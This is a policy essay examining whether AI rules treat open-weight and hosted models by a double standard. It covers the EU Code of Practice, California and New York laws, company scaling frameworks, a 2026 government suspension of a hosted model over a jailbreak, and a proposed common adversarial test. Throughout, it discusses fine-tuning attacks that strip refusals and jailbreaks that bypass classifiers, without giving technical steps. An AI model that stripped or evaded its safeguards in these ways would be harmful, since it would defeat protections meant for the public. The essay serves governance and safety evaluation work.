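Premise 3 of the double-standard objection is that rules require open-weight models to provide a protection that hosted models don't reliably provide. The rules' texts support this premise less well than the public dispute suggests. Two of the best-known American laws set no level of robustness. The clearest robustness requirement, in the European Union's Code of Practice, covers jailbreaking and tampering in the same sentence.

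Legislators and companies have written three kinds of rule. An outcome rule limits the risk a release may create and lets the developer choose the safeguards. A method rule specifies which safeguards the developer must use. A disclosure rule requires the developer to publish what it does but doesn't set a level of protection. Method rules can disadvantage open-weight developers most, because many common safeguards work only when the model runs on the provider's own servers.

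### Rules on outcomes

Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show it another way. The code's Safety and Security chapter is for the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include ordering recalls, were due to begin on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)).

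Companies that sign the Code agree to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Measure 5.1 requires their safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the company releases and distributes the model. A hosted provider whose customers can't retrain its model therefore has to guard mainly against jailbreaks, while an open developer has to expect tampering.

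The word "sufficiently" allows for safeguards that can be broken, and signatories must leave a safety margin for the chance that attackers will get around them or switch them off. The more signatories rely on a safeguard to justify the release, the more thoroughly they must test it. If a model would be harmless without its refusals, its developer has little need to prove that the refusals last, and OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss could support such an argument. But a developer making that argument must try at least as hard as a plausible attacker to bring out the model's dangerous abilities, and the Code lists fine-tuning among the techniques for doing so.

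Some parts of the Code suit hosted models better. A signatory that discovers an unacceptable risk may have to withdraw or recall its model, which an open developer can't fully do. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open models are hard to monitor, the Code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

Other parts are easier on open developers. Developers no longer have to protect a model's weights from theft once they have published them. Providers must give independent evaluators access to a version with the fewest safeguards, and publishing the weights is one accepted way of doing this. Signatories must monitor a model inside products only if they run those products themselves. These provisions mostly remove duties that would be pointless for an open model.

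The Code also contains a limited marginal-risk test. A developer can skip some of the work, such as independent evaluation, if its model is no more capable than a "safe reference model" and no more dangerous in other ways. The developer must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. An open developer therefore can't qualify just by pointing to an equally dangerous model that somebody else has published, which prevents developers from using one badly tested release to justify the next.

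California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was also an outcome rule. Its final version would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Legislators had replaced the earlier "reasonable assurance" standard with a duty to take reasonable care.

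The bill used the same words for open and hosted models, but it also made developers consider copies that other people had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost about $4,400, so the developer of a similar model would have had to consider altered copies. The bill made one allowance for open release by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

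Company frameworks mostly limit outcomes too. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff describe a model's protections in a Safeguards Report. An internal group assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy the model. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

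The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, and version 1.1 of Meta's, from July 2025. Version 3.0 of Google's framework allows general release of a model with a dangerous capability only after an internal body accepts its safety case. Meta's framework applies a marginal-risk test, based on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. A company can apply either framework to an open-weight model without changing the wording, but it will need different evidence.

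### Rules on methods

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, recommended an outcome for the whole industry and listed the methods Anthropic planned to use for its own models. Under the industry-wide recommendation, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require safeguards that are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic's planned methods included classifiers, special access for trusted users, and bug bounties.

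Even the recommended outcome assumes that the model is hosted. It covers harm that people cause through a company's products or by stealing the weights, but someone who downloads published weights does neither. On a literal reading, an open release would fall outside the recommendation, but an open model with that ability would almost certainly fail to meet its purpose, because anyone could remove the model's refusals. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has the same main sections.

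Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes alongside its policy, show how poorly a list of methods can fit open release. They describe four layers:

- access controls
- classifiers that screen prompts and answers immediately
- slower monitoring of answers
- a process for detecting and patching jailbreaks

All four depend on a provider that runs the model. That is reasonable in a company's plan for models it hosts, but if a legislature copied the list into law, no private copy of a model could comply, however harmless.

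Such copying is a realistic worry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and the new laws in California and New York. But so far, legislators have borrowed the idea of a published framework more than the specific safeguards. The EU Code mentions screening a model's inputs and outputs only as one of several examples, including filtering training data and delaying the publication of weights.

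*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (Partnership on AI, 2024) explicitly uses more than one standard. This voluntary guidance has separate checklists for advanced models with open access, frontier models with restricted release, and frontier models that a company uses only within its own products. Separate checklists can be fair, since it makes sense to ask a hosted provider how it monitors users and an open developer how its model behaves after tampering. They would be unfair if they let one kind of release leave the public at greater risk than another.

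### Disclosure duties

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't specify which safeguards a developer must use or how long they must withstand attack. A developer of open-weight models can comply by describing how it deals with tampering and then doing what it described.

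The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that prohibition and brought the act closer to California's law. The final act requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and it takes effect in January 2027.

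Premise 3 is therefore false of both laws. An open developer could still object to the paperwork, or worry that an honest account of its safeguards would make customers nervous, but these concerns are about disclosure rather than a robustness requirement. The reporting duties may even burden hosted providers more, because their logs let them discover more incidents that they must report, while an open developer may never learn how people use private copies of its model.

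### When an unequal effect is fair

Before any of these laws existed, Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) warned that rules that don't distinguish between open and closed developers can still "yield asymmetric compliance burdens". Its main example was liability for content produced with a modified model. A hosted provider can limit what customers change, but an open developer can't stop others from altering its model to produce illegal material.

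The researchers objected to such rules because they expected them both to burden open developers disproportionately and to do little to reduce risk. A rule that greatly reduces risk isn't unfair just because it burdens open developers more.

One of their other examples meets both parts of the complaint. Some proposals would have required licences for models trained with a great deal of computing. But the best-documented harms from open models were sexual images of children and of people who hadn't consented, made with image models that needed far less. Licensing the largest models would have burdened their developers without addressing those harms.

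The case for the requirements is stronger when they apply to a model like GLM-5.3. Altered copies of the model keep most of its hacking ability, nobody can monitor private copies, and the developer, Z.ai, can't withdraw them. A rule that required less evidence of safety from Z.ai than from a hosted provider would ignore those differences. The researchers' finding that evidence of marginal risk was "quite limited" was reasonable in December 2023, but it doesn't describe the evidence on hacking in 2026.

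A rule can also be unfair to open developers even when their models are more dangerous. If a government tested open models after tampering but didn't test hosted models after jailbreaking, it might still be right to block a particular open model. But the developer could fairly ask it to test jailbroken hosted models too.

### The June restriction and the charge in reverse

The most severe restriction of 2026 applied to a hosted model. In June, the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak, while people could still download Kimi K2.7, which produced the same output in Anthropic's tests. The Next Web describes the order as the first export control on specific AI models. Defenders of hosted models can also raise the double-standard objection, because the government restricted the model with stronger safeguards but not the one with weaker safeguards.

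The Next Web makes a related charge against Anthropic. In June, the company argued that the capability behind the order was widely available from other models. Six weeks later, defenders of open weights argued that restricting Chinese models would take them away only from people who follow the rules. The Next Web considers these the same argument, yet Anthropic didn't sign the open letter.

The article also gives a fair defense of Anthropic. Anthropic wanted to keep selling access to a model it controlled, which is different from giving everyone a permanent copy. A company can consistently think that the June order was excessive and that open release of a much more dangerous model would be a mistake. This answers the charge against Anthropic but doesn't explain why the government treated Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7 differently.

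Officials may have been worried about more than the output in Amazon's report. The model underlying Fable 5 is much better at hacking than Kimi K2.7. If the bypass could have reached those stronger abilities, the two models weren't equally dangerous, and the government had a reason to treat them differently. Anthropic denies that the bypass reached them, and there is little public evidence for the officials' view. If Anthropic is right, the order was probably disproportionate.

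Another explanation is that hosted models are easier to restrict than open models that have already been released. The government could cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 in a few hours, but no order could remove Kimi K2.7 from private computers. Officials responding to a new danger will therefore tend to restrict hosted models, and they will be tempted to restrict open models before release, while they still can. Neither tendency proves that a government prefers one kind of model. But the June order shows that hosted models can face stricter treatment than open ones, so premise 3 poorly describes how governments behave in general.

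If the output was routine defensive work, as Anthropic and Katie Moussouris maintain, the consistent response was for the government to leave both models available rather than try to ban Kimi K2.7 as well.

### Why capability gain decides

After the suspension, Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging the severity of a jailbreak:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
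- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can obtain the technique.

Anthropic designed the criteria to judge jailbreaks, but they can also be used to judge an open model with its refusals removed. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the evidence available in each case, and Anthropic didn't make them.

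| Criterion | Fable 5 bypass | Altered Llama 3.3 | Altered GLM-5.3 at its release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right | Low | High for hacking |
| Breadth | Low | High | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Unclear | High | High |
| Discoverability | Unclear | High | High |

The two altered models get the same ratings on everything except capability gain. Removing the refusals affects most subjects, so breadth is high. Each copy answers without special prompting, which Anthropic's proposal would count as easy to weaponize. Once someone publishes a copy, anybody can find it. These three ratings will be high for almost any popular open model, from a weak one released two years ago to the most capable one available, so only capability gain separates a harmless altered model from a dangerous one.

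This affects how a regulator should combine the scores, a question that Anthropic's June proposal left open. Suppose each criterion gets a score from 0 to 3. An altered Llama 3.3 might score 0 for capability gain and 3 for each of the others. A jailbreak that is narrow, difficult and hard to find, but gives experts a major new hacking ability, might score 3 for capability gain and 1 for each of the others. Adding and multiplying the scores give opposite rankings:

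| Case | Sum of scores | Product of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Altered Llama 3.3 | 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 0 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 0 |
| Narrow jailbreak with a large gain | 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3 |
| Altered GLM-5.3 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 | 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 |

Adding the scores would make the altered Llama look worse than the jailbreak, even though the Llama gives attackers nothing new. Under a rule based on the sum, nearly every open model would look alarming, and open developers would have a strong case that the rule applies a double standard. Multiplying avoids this, because a model that adds no capability scores zero however easily people can alter it. The rule needs this property, but the exact numbers don't matter much.

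Capability gain also depends on what already exists. GLM-5.3 scored high because earlier open models were worse at hacking. Now that people can download it, another open model of the same ability would score low, and so would a jailbreak of a hosted model that gave attackers nothing beyond what GLM-5.3 already does. Like every marginal-risk test, the criterion can therefore miss the risk from small gains that add up over successive releases.

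Company frameworks have a similar weakness. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't increase (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). Anthropic feared that developers with weak protections would set the pace if it paused alone, so its April policy separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. A poorly protected release, open or hosted, could therefore lower the standard for everyone else. The EU Code sensibly guards against this by requiring that a reference model's own risks be acceptable, and a severity scale could adopt the same requirement.

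### One test for both kinds of release

If capability gain matters most, a regulator can ask every developer the same question: after a realistic attack, how much more harm could someone do with this model than without it? A test based on that question would have four steps.

1. Choose the harm and the attackers, including their money, skill and time, and use the same attackers for both kinds of release.
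2. Let testers attack each model as outsiders could. They would try to jailbreak the full hosted service, with its classifiers, bans and patches in place. They would tamper with the open model and use any altered copies that people had already published.
3. Measure how much useful harmful work the testers can do beyond what they could do with existing tools whose risks are acceptable.
4. Apply the same limit to the result.

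Hosted models could fail the test. A provider that sold fine-tuning would have to let the testers use it. GPT-5.5 might fail a cyber test against skilled attackers, since AISI's specialists jailbroke it in six hours, before OpenAI updated its safeguards. Grok 4.5 might fail on chemical threats if its jailbroken answers proved accurate and more useful than existing sources. An altered Llama 3.3 would probably pass despite having no working refusals. Gpt-oss would have passed at release if OpenAI's assessment was right. The test could also fill a gap in FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which doesn't yet cover open-weight models.

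The attacks differ because attackers can do different things to open and hosted models. Casper and colleagues argue that assessing the real risks of open models requires tampering tests, and that users can trivially disable any filter supplied with the weights. Testing an open model with its filter on would therefore be as misleading as testing a hosted model without its classifiers.

The EU Code already contains most of this test, but it doesn't specify the attackers precisely for misuse. For the theft of weights, it describes a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. For misuse, developers need only match whichever attackers are relevant to the scenario. Two developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar models if one imagined a novice with a few hundred dollars and the other imagined a well-funded team. An open developer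 would have reason to complain if regulators tested its model against a team of experts but tested hosted models against a novice. The choice of attacker may make little difference for the open model, though, because a novice can download the copy that experts have altered.

A fair test would still need a larger safety margin for open models, because their developers can't respond if attackers later find a better technique or build tools that make the same weights more capable. The Code requires every signatory to consider how likely its safeguards are to become less effective. This duty is more burdensome for open developers because their models carry this added risk.

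### Whether the test would ban the best open models

The strongest complaint about using one test for open and closed models is that the most capable open models couldn't pass it. This is largely right for hacking, because developers have no proven way to protect an open model's hacking skills from misuse. A model with a large capability gain would fail unless its developer made it weaker or kept the weights private. The test would in effect limit how capable a model developers could publish.

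The ceiling would not restrict most open models, since most add little to what attackers can already do. It would also be less restrictive in biology, where a developer could filter the training data and keep a model's other abilities. But defenders of open release are mainly worried about models near the frontier, so the fact that older or smaller models may pass doesn't answer their complaint.

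Supporters of the test might reply that it only delays publication. Open models have trailed the best hosted ones at hacking by about four to seven months, and once an ability is widely available, another open model that has it adds little risk and should pass. But this relies on somebody else making the ability available. If every country enforced the test, no developer could be the first to publish a model with the ability, and the delay could become a permanent ban. If some countries didn't enforce it, developers there would publish first, and those who obeyed the test would always publish later.

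A common test therefore needs some other way for the ceiling to rise, and better defences could provide one. Once software companies have repaired the flaws that a model can find, and users have installed the repairs, the model can do less harm. A regulator could retest a blocked model against current defences every few months and publish the result, so that the developer knew what had to change. The Code offers a precedent for gradual release, since its possible safeguards include limiting access to vetted users and withholding the weights at first.

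Retesting wouldn't prevent the harm from waiting. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after hosted models had refused much of the work. A strict cyber limit might have kept the company from using GLM-5.2 that month. Regulators would have to weigh that loss against the attacks they expected the limit to prevent. They could reduce the loss by requiring hosted providers to give verified defenders quick access to less restricted models, but a defender would then depend on a provider's approval and might have to send it sensitive data.

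People can weigh those tradeoffs differently and still agree that the test is consistent. Someone who thinks open research and competition are worth more risk can argue for a higher limit for both open and hosted models. They could also argue for a higher limit for open models alone, on the grounds that publishing weights brings benefits that hosting doesn't. That may be a good argument, but regulators who accepted it would be applying two standards, with the more lenient one for open models.
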